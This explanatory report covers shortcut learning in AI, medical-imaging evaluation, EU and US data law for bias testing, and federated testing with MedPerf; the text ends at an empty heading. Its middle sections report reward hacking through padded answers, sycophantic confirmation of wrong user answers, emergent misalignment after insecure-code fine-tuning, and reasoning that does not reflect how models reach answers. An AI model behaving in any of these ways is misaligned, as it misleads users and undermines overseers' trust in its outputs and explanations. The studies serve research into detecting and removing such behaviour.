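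Results for more recent models vary. In *IMCBench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about medical images, removing the image lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 0.29 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.49). GPT-5.2's score fell by 0.17, which could be due to chance. *CaseScope* (2026), a benchmark of pathology cases, reports an image effect of +6.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, +5.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Haiku 5.5.

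### Swapping the image

Removing the image has a drawback: the result depends on how a model handles a missing image. Some models refuse to answer, and others always answer "no". Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, therefore also swapped the images. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a certain abnormality was present, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. The correct answer stays the same if both patients have the same label for that abnormality and changes if their labels differ.

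The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that changed. The first row is a classifier that receives only the image.

| System | New X-ray has the opposite label | New X-ray has the same label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 59.5 | 17.7 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 | 22.7 |
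| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(Gemma's difference isn't exactly the first number minus the second because it left some questions unanswered.)

The difference between the two percentages matters more than either one alone. Mistral's answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed, so the image affected them but the abnormality hardly did. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Even the systems that used the image kept about half of their correct answers when the label was reversed.

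Ordinary accuracy hid much of this. In 452 of the 2,548 questions, the abnormality was always present. A text-only version of MedGemma nearly always answers "yes", so it scored 91.8% on these, 4.5 points better than Gemma-4-26B. On a balanced set of 200 cases, the systems scored between 50% and 73%, while two radiologists scored 86% and 82%. All the systems have open weights, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

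### What a reward model can mistake for quality

A reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers usually train it so that the scores predict which of two answers people preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 700 of 1,000 pairs, mostly because it was more complete. A reward model that scored answers only by length would agree with them 70% of the time. But once a language model learned to pad its answers to raise its score, longer answers would no longer tend to be better.

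Selecting answers by score can make this worse. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are padded, and the reward model always scores these higher than the others. If the developer generates four answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, about 76% of the kept answers (1 − 0.7⁴) will be padded. A model trained on them will probably pad more often.

A developer can test for this with a counterfactual edit, by adding sentences that only repeat what the answer already says and measuring how much the score rises. Ravuru and Srivastava's automated search for patterns could also suggest less obvious features to test.

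A reward model could also learn to reward agreement with the user instead of quality. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems in which a user proposes an answer and the model confirms it. The user was always right, so the group with wrong proposals, in the terms used for the X-rays, was empty. "Confirm the answer" therefore fitted the data as well as "confirm the answer if it is correct", and the fine-tuned models also confirmed wrong answers.

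The researchers then had each model generate new answers, used various methods to select or revise them, and trained the model on the results. Wrong confirmations became less common in only 25% of 174 runs. They became more common when the researchers used a publicly available reward model to select answers. When the researchers trained each model on its own answers without selection, the rate barely changed (−0.7 points), which suggests that selection contributed to the increase.

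It's less clear that high scores specifically favoured agreement. In most of the experiments, high-scoring answers were about as likely to be bad as low-scoring ones. The problem also seems to depend on earlier training. In a comparison of Llama models, wrong confirmations rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base models but didn't rise in models already trained to follow instructions.

Africa and Mani also tested a more conventional spurious correlation in restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned "ambiance" mostly had ratings of 3 or 4, and the researchers reversed this link in the test data. Training the models on their own selected or revised answers reduced the problem in 50% of 173 runs, no better than chance. This makes sense because a model can rely on a shortcut and still be perfectly consistent.

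### How insecure code can make a model malicious

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about ethics, history and personal advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a spurious correlation between a task and a persona.

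The code examples came from another language model, whose instructions asked for subtle, hidden vulnerabilities, as if from someone with malicious intent. Every example therefore taught both the task and the persona. A language model can write in many voices, and one can think of its answers as a mixture:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, persona) · P(persona | prompt)

Suppose a model has a malicious persona that gives harmful advice 90% of the time, and its other personas never do. If fine-tuning only on code raises the probability of the malicious persona from 0.1% to 10% on every prompt, the share of answers with harmful advice rises from 0.09% to 9%, even on topics like cooking or history.

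The best evidence for this explanation is a control experiment by Betley and colleagues. They kept the insecure code but presented it as teaching material, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. The task was the same, so the change in persona probably caused the different result.

People who secretly put vulnerabilities in other people's code are usually malicious, but the correlation between such code and malice is still spurious by the definition used here. It doesn't hold when a developer wants a model to produce such code only for security tests, without malice elsewhere.

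### Removing the persona with GRASP

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' repair, GRASP, doesn't require anyone to know what the unwanted persona is. It works with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's original weight matrices unchanged and learns a small correction, ΔW, to each of them:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each correction ΔW, find the pair of directions u and v that accounts for the largest part of it (its first singular vectors). Roughly, v is the pattern the correction responds to, and u is the effect it has.
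3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the start. At every step, remove the part of the gradient g that would rebuild that pattern:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ · uvᵀ

Here ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of the two matrices and adding the results. If u and v are both (1, 0), then uvᵀ has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. A gradient with rows (5, 1) and (2, 3) becomes one with rows (0, 1) and (2, 3), so the second fine-tune can change every weight except the top-left one.

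For the first pair of directions to represent the persona and not the task, three things have to be true:

- The persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, though not always equally hard.
- The task is varied, so its effect is spread over many directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes many kinds of vulnerability.
- The persona's push is much stronger than the task's. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect this because the original model has no reason to associate the two, so the persona comes as a surprise and produces large gradients.

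Under these assumptions, they prove that the match between the directions found and the persona's true directions, where 1 is perfect, is at least

1 − 2m / (s√r)

minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here s is the strength of the persona's push, m is the strength of the task's, and r is the number of directions the task is spread over. If s is ten times m and r is 16, the match is at least 0.95. If s equals m and r is 4, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

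Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as a safeguard, because the theorem doesn't imply that the method will find a persona when none is dominant. But the algorithm still removes the strongest direction, so if that direction belongs to the task, GRASP will make the model worse at the task. They recommend inspecting the directions first, which brings back some of the human judgement the method was supposed to avoid.

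They tested GRASP on insecure code, on bad medical advice, and on finance posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with GRASP:

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour on unrelated topics | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.0% misaligned | 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% → 0.5% misaligned | 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
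| Right-leaning finance posts | 47.3% → 39.7% right-leaning | 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

The insecure-code result is the strongest. Its task score is the share of code with vulnerabilities, because the fine-tuning was meant to teach the model to write insecure code. The ordinary model's 4.0% misalignment rate excludes incoherent answers. Including them raises the rate to 59.1%, but GRASP still had no misaligned answers.

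In the medical experiment, the models answered 800 general prompts, so the improvement amounts to fewer than 20 answers. The finance result is the least impressive. GRASP produced a better model than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the original model was better than both. Before any fine-tuning, it gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time and scored 1.69 for its financial advice.

### How concept ablation differs

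Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) acts on the model's activations instead of its gradients. After someone identifies a direction that represents the unwanted concept, the method removes it from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without the concept. P-ClArC similarly removes the direction of a tag from an image classifier.

This also blocks legitimate uses of the concept. For example, a model learning to give financial advice may need to represent political positions to explain a proposed tax. GRASP does not change the existing representation and only stops fine-tuning from strengthening the link to it.

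In the insecure-code experiment, two versions of concept ablation left 0.5% and 2.4% of answers misaligned, with task scores of 84.8% and 87.3%. GRASP did better on both measures, but the ablation figures seem to have been published previously, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. In the medical experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues ran a version of concept ablation with the directions that GRASP had found. It left more answers misaligned than GRASP did (1.3% compared with 0.5%) but had a higher task score (2.85 compared with 2.28). It is still unclear whether GRASP's more selective approach generally preserves more of the task.

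### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not describe which cue they used or how they reached the answer. When Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about images they hadn't supplied, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers' text-only model wrote explanations of X-rays that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. So an explanation that mentions a shadow in the left lung doesn't show that the model used the shadow, or even that it received an X-ray.

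Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, investigated how written reasoning and answers come apart. They trained small networks on sums with one intermediate step, such as:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The written step, 18 − 19, gives −1, which becomes 96 because the arithmetic wraps around at 97. A network can produce exactly the same text whether it uses that step or ignores it and calculates the answer directly from the original sum.

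To test whether a network uses an intermediate step in its reasoning, the researchers made a counterfactual edit to that step. If the step becomes 50 − 19, a network that uses it should answer 31, while one that ignores it will still answer 96.

With clean training data, the networks learned to use the written step, although they could have fitted the data equally well by ignoring it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, because the second step requires one operation and the original sum requires two. This preference for simple rules helped here, though it also leads image classifiers to rely on tags.

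The researchers then corrupted some of the intermediate steps in the training data while leaving the final answers correct. The networks kept using the written step until corruption passed a certain level, then increasingly calculated the answer from the original sum instead, so a network could write a wrong step and still give the right answer. The threshold depended on how often the original sum was also corrupted, since the networks tended to use whichever source was more reliable.

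These networks had only three layers and were trained on one kind of problem, so the thresholds don't apply to large language models. But the experiment shows that ordinary training on imperfect examples is enough to separate the reasoning from the answer.

It may be possible to train models to rely less on such shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to examples that mainly teach the final answer, or whose gradients don't match those from a trusted validation set. The method needs validation data in which the shortcut fails, and the paper tests it only on synthetic problems with a very small network. It also looks questionable that, when an example's gradient agrees only slightly with the validation gradient, the method removes the part that agrees.

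For a deployed model, testing the suspected cue directly is safer than relying on the model's explanation. If the explanation for a pneumonia diagnosis cites a shadow on the X-ray, a tester can swap in an X-ray from a patient without pneumonia and keep the rest of the question the same. If the diagnosis doesn't change, the shadow probably wasn't the reason for it.

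## What does the law require of such tests, and what does it allow with personal data?

To trace a drop in performance to an artefact, testers often need to know the hospital, scanner and date of each image, and sometimes the patient's ethnicity. These details can also help someone identify a patient, so hospitals tend to remove them before sharing records. Without them, testers can see that a model does worse at a new hospital but not why. In the pancreas study, for example, missing scanner settings made it harder to identify the shortcut.

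De-identification can also change the images. Suppose software blacks out the corner of every test X-ray in case the tag there includes a name. The hospital's everyday images still have tags, so a model that uses both the tag and the lungs might do well in the test and still make mistakes in the clinic.

The conflict also arises outside medicine. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) gives an example based on a real Dutch audit, in which an agency uses students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' home to look for student-grant fraud. Any of these could stand in for ethnicity, but the agency can check this only if it knows the students' ethnicity. Public statistics by postcode probably wouldn't be good enough, because they describe everyone in an area, not just the students with grants.

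### The duty to test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include much of the AI in medical devices and many systems for tasks such as hiring. Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital.

Article 9(8) requires the provider to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, using measures and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. These thresholds are similar to the pass mark in a good test plan, but the article doesn't require testing on data from another hospital.

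Article 10 comes closer to requiring an external test. In the amended text (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*), paragraph 3 requires training and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will be used on. Paragraph 4 requires the data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. A company that sells a model in Spain would therefore find it hard to justify testing only on Swedish patients.

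But a random split of data from a representative mix of hospitals could arguably satisfy both paragraphs, and it would contain any artefact those hospitals share. The provider must also examine the data for biases and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them, though the article doesn't specify how.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

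The duties may also shrink for medical devices. The amendment allows the European Commission to limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives at least equal protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Until then, the maker of an X-ray model can't be sure how much of Article 10 will apply, although the EU's separate medical device rules already require clinical evidence.

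### The ban on using health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the use of special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include health, genetic and ethnic data. Age and sex aren't among them, but a chest X-ray with a diagnosis is health data. A test on identifiable patient records therefore needs an exception even if it doesn't compare ethnic groups.

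Three of the exceptions are particularly relevant to medical tests:

- **Explicit consent.** This is hard to get for thousands of archived X-rays, and patients who are too ill to reply would be missing from the test. Van Bekkum adds that consent is often invalid when the organisation asking for it has power over the person.
- **Scientific research.** This exception requires a basis in EU or national law, and safeguards such as using no more data than necessary.
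- **Public health.** This can include ensuring the quality and safety of health care and medical devices, but it also requires a basis in EU or national law.

National laws differ, so a test at hospitals in five countries may need five legal analyses. Van Bekkum knew of no national law with an exception specifically for removing bias from AI systems.

The tester also needs one of the GDPR's general grounds for using personal data. For providers of high-risk systems, van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible ground, because Article 10 of the AI Act requires them to examine their data for bias. That argument is weaker until the requirement applies in 2027 or 2028, so a provider that tests earlier may need another ground, such as a legitimate interest.

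### Article 4a and its six conditions

Article 4a of the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It replaces Article 10(5), which had almost the same conditions but covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council wanted providers to be able to use the exception while they prepare for the postponed duties.

Using the data must be "strictly necessary", and all six of these conditions must hold:

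| Condition | What it means for an artefact test |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | If anonymised images that still list the make of scanner would reveal the shortcut, the tester has to use those |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | A code replaces the patient's name, but the scanner and date can stay |
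| (c) Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the records |
| (d) No other party receives the data or gets access to them | The tester can't pass the records to another laboratory to repeat the test |
| (e) Deletion once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The tester can't keep the records as a permanent test set |
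| (f) Written reasons why the data were strictly necessary and other data would not do | The tester has to explain why it needs each sensitive field |

The conflict between privacy and artefact detection can help a tester meet condition (a). If the suspected artefact appeared when a hospital replaced its scanner, and anonymisation removes the dates, then anonymised data won't be enough to detect it. But the tester has to show this for that particular artefact. A general claim that real data are better probably wouldn't meet the condition.

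Strict necessity also limits how many records a tester can use. Van Bekkum, drawing on decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, explains that a tester must choose the least intrusive method that works, and suggests using a sample of the data instead of the whole set. But a random sample may contain too few exceptions to the correlation, so a tester would do better to select patients from each group deliberately.

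Strict necessity is also a reason to start with tests on data the developer already holds, such as tests that remove the lungs from X-ray images.

Deleting the records under condition (e) keeps a developer from reusing the test set until its results become unreliable. But a developer who retrains the model a year later will have to obtain new records, and nobody else can check the original result. Condition (e) applies only to the sensitive data, so the developer can presumably keep anonymous results, such as the model's sensitivity for each scanner.

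The exception doesn't replace the rest of the GDPR. In the EDPB and EDPS's *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities stressed that all the GDPR's conditions still apply, and that they are the ones who should supervise this use of data. (The EDPB is the board of national data protection authorities, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions.)

### Deployers and systems that aren't high-risk

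Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They have to meet the same six conditions, and the bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

The old rule left a gap because its exception covered only high-risk systems. Van Bekkum describes a Dutch dating app whose matching algorithm put some users at a disadvantage. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told the company in 2023 to correct this, but dating apps aren't high-risk under the Act, so the company couldn't have used the exception. It probably could now, if it met the conditions.

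The addition of deployers matters for medical AI because many shortcuts appear only at the hospital that uses the model. A hospital can now rely on Article 4a to check whether the model it bought misses cases among patients scanned on one of its machines, if this counts as bias. It's less clear whether a hospital only considering a purchase is already a deployer, since the Act defines a deployer as someone who uses the system.

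The data protection authorities supported the extension in principle but wanted tighter limits. The Commission's proposal had required only that the use of data be "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" for the new cases. The EDPB and EDPS asked lawmakers to restore "strictly necessary", and the lawmakers did. The authorities also wanted the exception for systems that aren't high-risk to apply only if the possible harm was "sufficiently serious". The final text omits those words but limits the kinds of harm that count.

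The final text states that the extension creates no duty to look for bias, so a hospital can't use Article 4a(2) to claim a legal obligation to run the test. It needs a different general ground under the GDPR.

### Is a hospital tag a "bias"?

The tag-only model misses sick patients who have no tag. They may be of any age, sex or ethnicity, so the shortcut can harm many people without disadvantaging any protected group. Whether Article 4a covers a search for such an artefact depends on the meaning of "bias", which the Act doesn't define.

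The wording favours a broad reading of "bias" that includes more than discrimination. Article 10 mentions biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights *or* lead to illegal discrimination. A model that misses pneumonia in untagged patients clearly affects their health. The preamble to the 2026 amendment refers to the adverse effects of biases, "including discrimination", which suggests that other effects count too.

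Van Bekkum, who wrote before the amendment, is more cautious. He accepts that even a calculation error could be a "bias" under Article 10, but he thinks the most sensible meaning for the exception is the over- or under-representation of a group, because the Act's original preamble gave preventing discrimination as the exception's aim. The data protection authorities repeat the three kinds of harm and don't require the harm to fall on a protected group, but they insist on narrow exceptions. They asked for examples of biases in systems that aren't high-risk, and the only example in the final preamble concerns tools that could wrongly deny people public permits or licences.

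The broad reading seems stronger for a diagnostic model, where a shortcut can lead directly to missed disease. It would be hard to apply to a program that sorts film reviews, where a lower score harms nobody's health or rights. A provider who relies on the broad reading should probably record which patients the suspected shortcut could harm and how.

A second difficulty with external tests is that the law may not let a provider collect the data for them. Van Bekkum argues that the old exception covered only biases in the datasets used for development, not biases in the model itself or biases that arise when someone uses it in a new setting. Article 4a(1) still refers to the same parts of Article 10, so his argument may still apply to providers of high-risk systems.

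However, the Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of a system before it goes on the market. Another hospital's X-rays fit that definition if the provider uses them for its final test, and Article 10 then requires the provider to examine them for bias. Article 4a(2), which covers deployers, doesn't mention development datasets. A hospital that checks a model on its own patients may therefore have a clearer right to look for bias than the company that built the model.

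### Can an outside tester use the exception?

Article 4a names only providers and deployers. A university or auditor that tests someone else's model is usually neither, so it can't rely on the article in its own right. University researchers would normally need the research exception instead.

A provider could hire an auditor to run the test on its behalf, but condition (d) forbids access by "other parties". Under the GDPR, a company that handles data only on someone else's instructions is a *processor*, not a "third party". One could argue that an auditor working as a processor isn't an "other party" either, but the AI Act uses a different term from the GDPR and doesn't define it. Even if that's right, it covers only auditors who follow the provider's instructions on how to use the data, and an independent auditor may want to make those decisions itself.

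It's also uncertain whether a provider can receive records from someone else. Van Bekkum thinks condition (d) rules out whole data-sharing platforms, but he thinks a trusted organisation that already holds the data could perhaps share them with the provider. His example is anonymised data from a national statistics office, which doesn't settle much because a provider doesn't need the exception for truly anonymous data.

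The data protection authorities' advice on bias detection doesn't discuss outside testers. The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR apply together. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026), these will cover bias detection and include concrete examples, and they could be final by the end of the year. Until then, the safest arrangement is probably for the provider's or hospital's own staff to handle the records, while the outside tester designs the test and sees only anonymous results.

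### Permits under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) is an EU law that will make health records available for "secondary use", meaning purposes other than treating the patient. Each country must set up a health data access body to decide on applications for data permits. Permitted research includes the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", such as those in medical devices and AI systems, if the research serves public health or the quality and safety of care. A company could therefore apply for a permit just to test a finished model.

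*Driving AI Health Innovation through the European Health Data Space* (Cervera de la Cruz, Hazel and colleagues, 2026) explains that permit holders get anonymised data by default. They can use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, only if they show that they need personal data for their purpose. As with condition (a), a tester who needs scan dates would have to explain why. Permit holders pay a fee, work in a secure computing environment, and can download only results that aren't personal data.

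A permit would solve some of the problems with Article 4a, since an applicant doesn't have to be a provider or deployer and doesn't have to show that an artefact counts as "bias". It could also give testers access to data from several countries. However, patients can opt out, so a test set may under-represent groups that opt out more often.

The rules on secondary use mostly apply from March 2029, and those for some types of data, such as genetic data, from 2031. The high-risk duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, so for more than seven months their makers must test on representative data without the system designed to provide it. Delays could lengthen this gap. Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues note that some countries, including Germany, are having difficulty even with the necessary electronic records.

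### De-identification in the United States

HIPAA, the main federal privacy law for American health records, applies to health-care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. It doesn't restrict the use of de-identified data, and it allows two ways to de-identify a record.

Under the *safe harbour* method, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, such as names, record numbers and exact dates, and must not know of any way to identify a patient from what remains. Under *expert determination*, a person with suitable statistical training concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the reasons.

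A hospital can also share a *limited data set* for research, public health or its own operations. This is still protected health information, so the recipient must sign an agreement that restricts its use and forbids attempts to identify or contact patients. The table compares what the safe harbour and a limited data set preserve:

| Detail | Safe harbour | Limited data set |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the scan | Year only | Full date |
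| Place | State, and often the first three digits of the postcode | Town, state and full postcode |
| Scanner's serial number | Removed | Removed |
| Scanner's make and model | Can generally stay | Can generally stay |
| Patient's age | Exact up to 89 | Exact |
| Patient's ethnicity | Can stay | Can stay |

American law therefore makes it relatively easy to compare ethnic groups, while in Europe ethnicity is among the most strictly protected data. The safe harbour is poorly suited to finding artefacts linked to a hospital or a date. If a hospital replaced its scanner in June, the year alone doesn't show which images were taken before the change and which after.

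Expert determination is more flexible. A tester usually needs to know only which images came from the same hospital, so a code such as "hospital A" may be enough. Some hospitals also shift each patient's dates by a random number of days. This preserves the time between a patient's scans but hides whether they were taken before or after an event such as the installation of a new scanner. If the expert agrees that it's safe, adding a field that marks each scan as "before" or "after" would restore this information.

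Researchers who need identifiable records can ask an ethics board to waive the requirement for patients' permission. The board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal, and that the study couldn't practicably go ahead without both the waiver and the identifiable data. The researchers must also plan to destroy identifiers as early as possible, unless they have a good reason to keep them. These conditions resemble Article 4a's, but they apply whether or not an artefact counts as bias.

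A hospital that only checks how well a model works on its own patients may not need a waiver, because HIPAA lets hospitals use their records for quality assessment. A contractor can help under a suitable agreement. But if the main aim is to produce knowledge for others, the work is research and the research rules apply.

### An American company and a Spanish hospital

Suppose an American company has built a model that detects pneumonia and plans to sell it in the EU. In late 2026, it wants to test the model on X-rays from a hospital in Spain. The company suspects that the model's predictions rely on the make of scanner, so it needs to know which scanner took each image and when.

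**Copying the records.** The hospital could replace patients' names with codes and send the records to the company. The records would still be personal data, at least for the hospital, so it would need an exception to the ban on processing health data, a legal basis for sharing the records, and an approved way to transfer them to the United States, such as standard contractual clauses. If the hospital had prepared the records under Article 4a, condition (d) of that article would forbid it to send them. The company could try to rely on Article 4a in its own right, as the model's provider, but it's unclear whether the article lets a provider receive another organisation's records.

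**Anonymising the records first** would avoid most of the GDPR, but the hospital might have to remove the dates that the company needs. Draft guidelines the EDPB published in July 2026 could make this easier. According to Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026), the same data can be personal for an organisation that has the means to identify patients and anonymous for an independent recipient that has no realistic way to do so. The company might then be able to keep the dates and scanner details without the GDPR applying to its test.

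However, this wouldn't work if the company tested the model on the hospital's instructions. The company would then be a processor, and under the draft guidelines, data that are personal for an organisation are also personal for its processors. The company would have to decide for itself why and how to use the data, and also be unable to identify anyone. The guidelines are open for comment until 30 October 2026 and may change, so building a test around them would be risky.

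An American company can't apply directly for data through the European Health Data Space (EHDS) until the United States joins, and the rules that allow it to join don't take effect until March 2035. The United States would also have to offer European researchers equivalent access to American data. Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues suggest working with a European institution or setting up a European subsidiary, which could apply for a permit once the system opens in 2029. The GDPR's transfer rules would still apply, and the EHDS may add conditions for sending some anonymised health data abroad.

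The company could send the model to Spain, where the hospital would run it on its own computers and return only the results for each scanner and period. The hospital would still need a legal basis for the test, probably Spain's research rules or, if it counts as a deployer, Article 4a. But no patient records would leave the hospital, so the company wouldn't need a transfer agreement or have to establish whether it can receive the data. The hospital would have to check that the results don't identify anyone, for example by merging groups with only one or two patients. For a test in 2026, this is probably the most practical option.

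A Spanish company that wanted to test its model on an American hospital's records could get them more easily. The hospital could send a limited data set with full dates, and HIPAA has no general ban on sending data abroad. But the GDPR applies to a company based in the EU wherever the patients live, so the Spanish company would still need an exception to use the records unless they counted as anonymous when it held them.

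## How can a model be tested without handing over patient records?

A tester can run the model on the hospital's own computers without receiving any records, as the American company could do in Spain. The tester can also download a public archive, work inside a secure environment that someone else controls, or use artificial records. These options protect patients to different degrees, and each makes some checks for artefacts difficult or impossible.

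### Public archives

Archives of de-identified X-rays and scans are the easiest source of outside data. The tester has the images, so they can mask the lungs, paste in a tag, compute heatmaps or ask a radiologist to relabel the cases the model got wrong.

Once an archive publishes its data, nobody can recall the copies, so patients' privacy depends on what the archive removed beforehand. A head scan, for example, can show the shape of a patient's face, so some archives erase the face. This can also create an artefact, since archives that use different software may leave differently shaped gaps.

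Archives often omit details that would help find a shortcut, as the pancreas archives did. A tester who suspects that the shortcut comes from the scanner should therefore first check that the archive records which scanner produced each image.

Popular archives may also overlap with the training data, especially if the developer started from a network that someone else had trained. Suppose a model is right about 95% of the images it has already seen and 75% of new ones. If 30% of the archive was in its training data, it will score 81%. Searching for exact and near copies can reveal the overlap, but only if the developer has a full list of the training images.

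If a tester can't find enough sick patients in one archive, adding some from another would recreate the problem with the pancreas scans.

### Sending the model to the hospital

In *federated evaluation*, the developer sends the finished model to several hospitals, each hospital runs it on its own patients, and only the scores come back. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe an open platform for this. MedPerf uses containers, which are packages of software that run in much the same way on different computers. A test works like this:

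1. A committee, which may include doctors, regulators and patients' representatives, defines the task, the patients, the labelling method and the measures. It supplies three containers: one to prepare the data, one with an example model and one to calculate the scores. MedPerf's administrator approves the test.
2. Each hospital labels its data and runs the preparation container, which converts the data to a common format, checks for faults and computes summary statistics. If the hospital agrees, the statistics go to MedPerf's server. The committee then decides whether to accept the dataset.
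3. Developers put their models into containers. The committee accepts those that pass a compatibility test.
4. The hospital downloads a model, reviews it for safety and runs it. The scoring container compares the predictions with the labels and writes a results file.
5. The hospital reads the file and decides whether to upload it. The platform then combines the approved results and shares them under the committee's rules.

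The server never holds patient data or the models. The model doesn't need an internet connection while it runs, so the hospital can more easily know exactly what information will leave its systems. Karargyris and colleagues point out that scores contain far less information than the updates hospitals exchange when they train a model together.

Scores can still reveal something about a patient. If a hospital reports accuracy for a group with one member, anyone who can identify that person learns whether the model was right about them. Someone who also knows the model's prediction could work out the diagnosis.

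### From pilots to 32 institutions

The first pilots mostly tested the software. Two, on outlining brain tumours and the pancreas, used public data and treated each source as if it were a hospital. A third used private videos to recognise the stages of an operation.

The 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge was a much more demanding test, in which the organisers sent 41 models for outlining brain tumours to 32 institutions on six continents. According to *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, adding 24 institutions that kept their own data gave the challenge more than four times as many test cases as an earlier centralised competition, from three more continents.

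The best model's median Dice score, the measure of overlap used for the surgery model, was above 0.9 at most institutions. But all the leading models did worse at some of them, and there were bad failures on individual cases even at institutions that had supplied training data. The top models scored similarly within each institution, but their scores varied much more between institutions. A hospital choosing among these models would therefore learn more from testing the best few on its own patients than from their overall ranking.

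Setting up the software took several weeks, mainly because every institution had different computers and the organisers had to solve problems by email and video call. Five institutions could run only some of the models. Computing time was less of a problem, since one graphics processor could run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours.

Larger studies have since used MedPerf. MLCommons, the non-profit organisation behind it, reported that 51 institutions had joined a second FeTS study by August 2024, this one of patients already treated for a brain tumour. In India, The Indian Express' *IIT Kanpur’s BODH AI could make hospital data gathering safer, surer* describes a planned national system that also sends models to the data and returns only results. Its designers intend to guard against test sets becoming less reliable through repeated use.

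### What a returned average hides

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 400 patients with pneumonia, 380 of whom have a tag on their X-rays. The model catches 361 of the tagged patients (95%) and 6 of the 20 untagged ones (30%). If the hospital returns only the overall sensitivity, the developer sees 92% and has no reason to suspect a shortcut.

The committee can prevent this by having the scoring container report results for each group separately. But in MedPerf, that container receives predictions and labels, not images, so someone has to record the tags during data preparation, either by hand or with a program that detects them. The scanner, the ward and any other detail that might matter also have to be recorded then.

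Hospitals also have to record these details in the same way. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) rates MedPerf as only partly meeting its requirement for harmonised data, because each test relies on its own preparation software. If one hospital lists the scanner's maker and another lists only an internal room number, nobody can compare results by scanner.

Masking and counterfactual edits are possible too. The preparation container could write a second copy of each X-ray with the corner covered, and the scoring container could report how often the diagnosis changed. The hospital's staff would need to check some of the edited images, since the developer can't see whether the cover hid the tag or part of a lung.

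Unexpected artefacts are much harder to discover. The FeTS organisers could examine failures only among images that they held centrally or that institutions later agreed to share. In some of these, the best model had mistaken signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour, and in others it had missed small, separate areas of tumour. The organisers lacked images and details about the patients and scans from the remaining institutions, which limited what they could learn about the causes of failures there.

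### Labels that nobody outside can check

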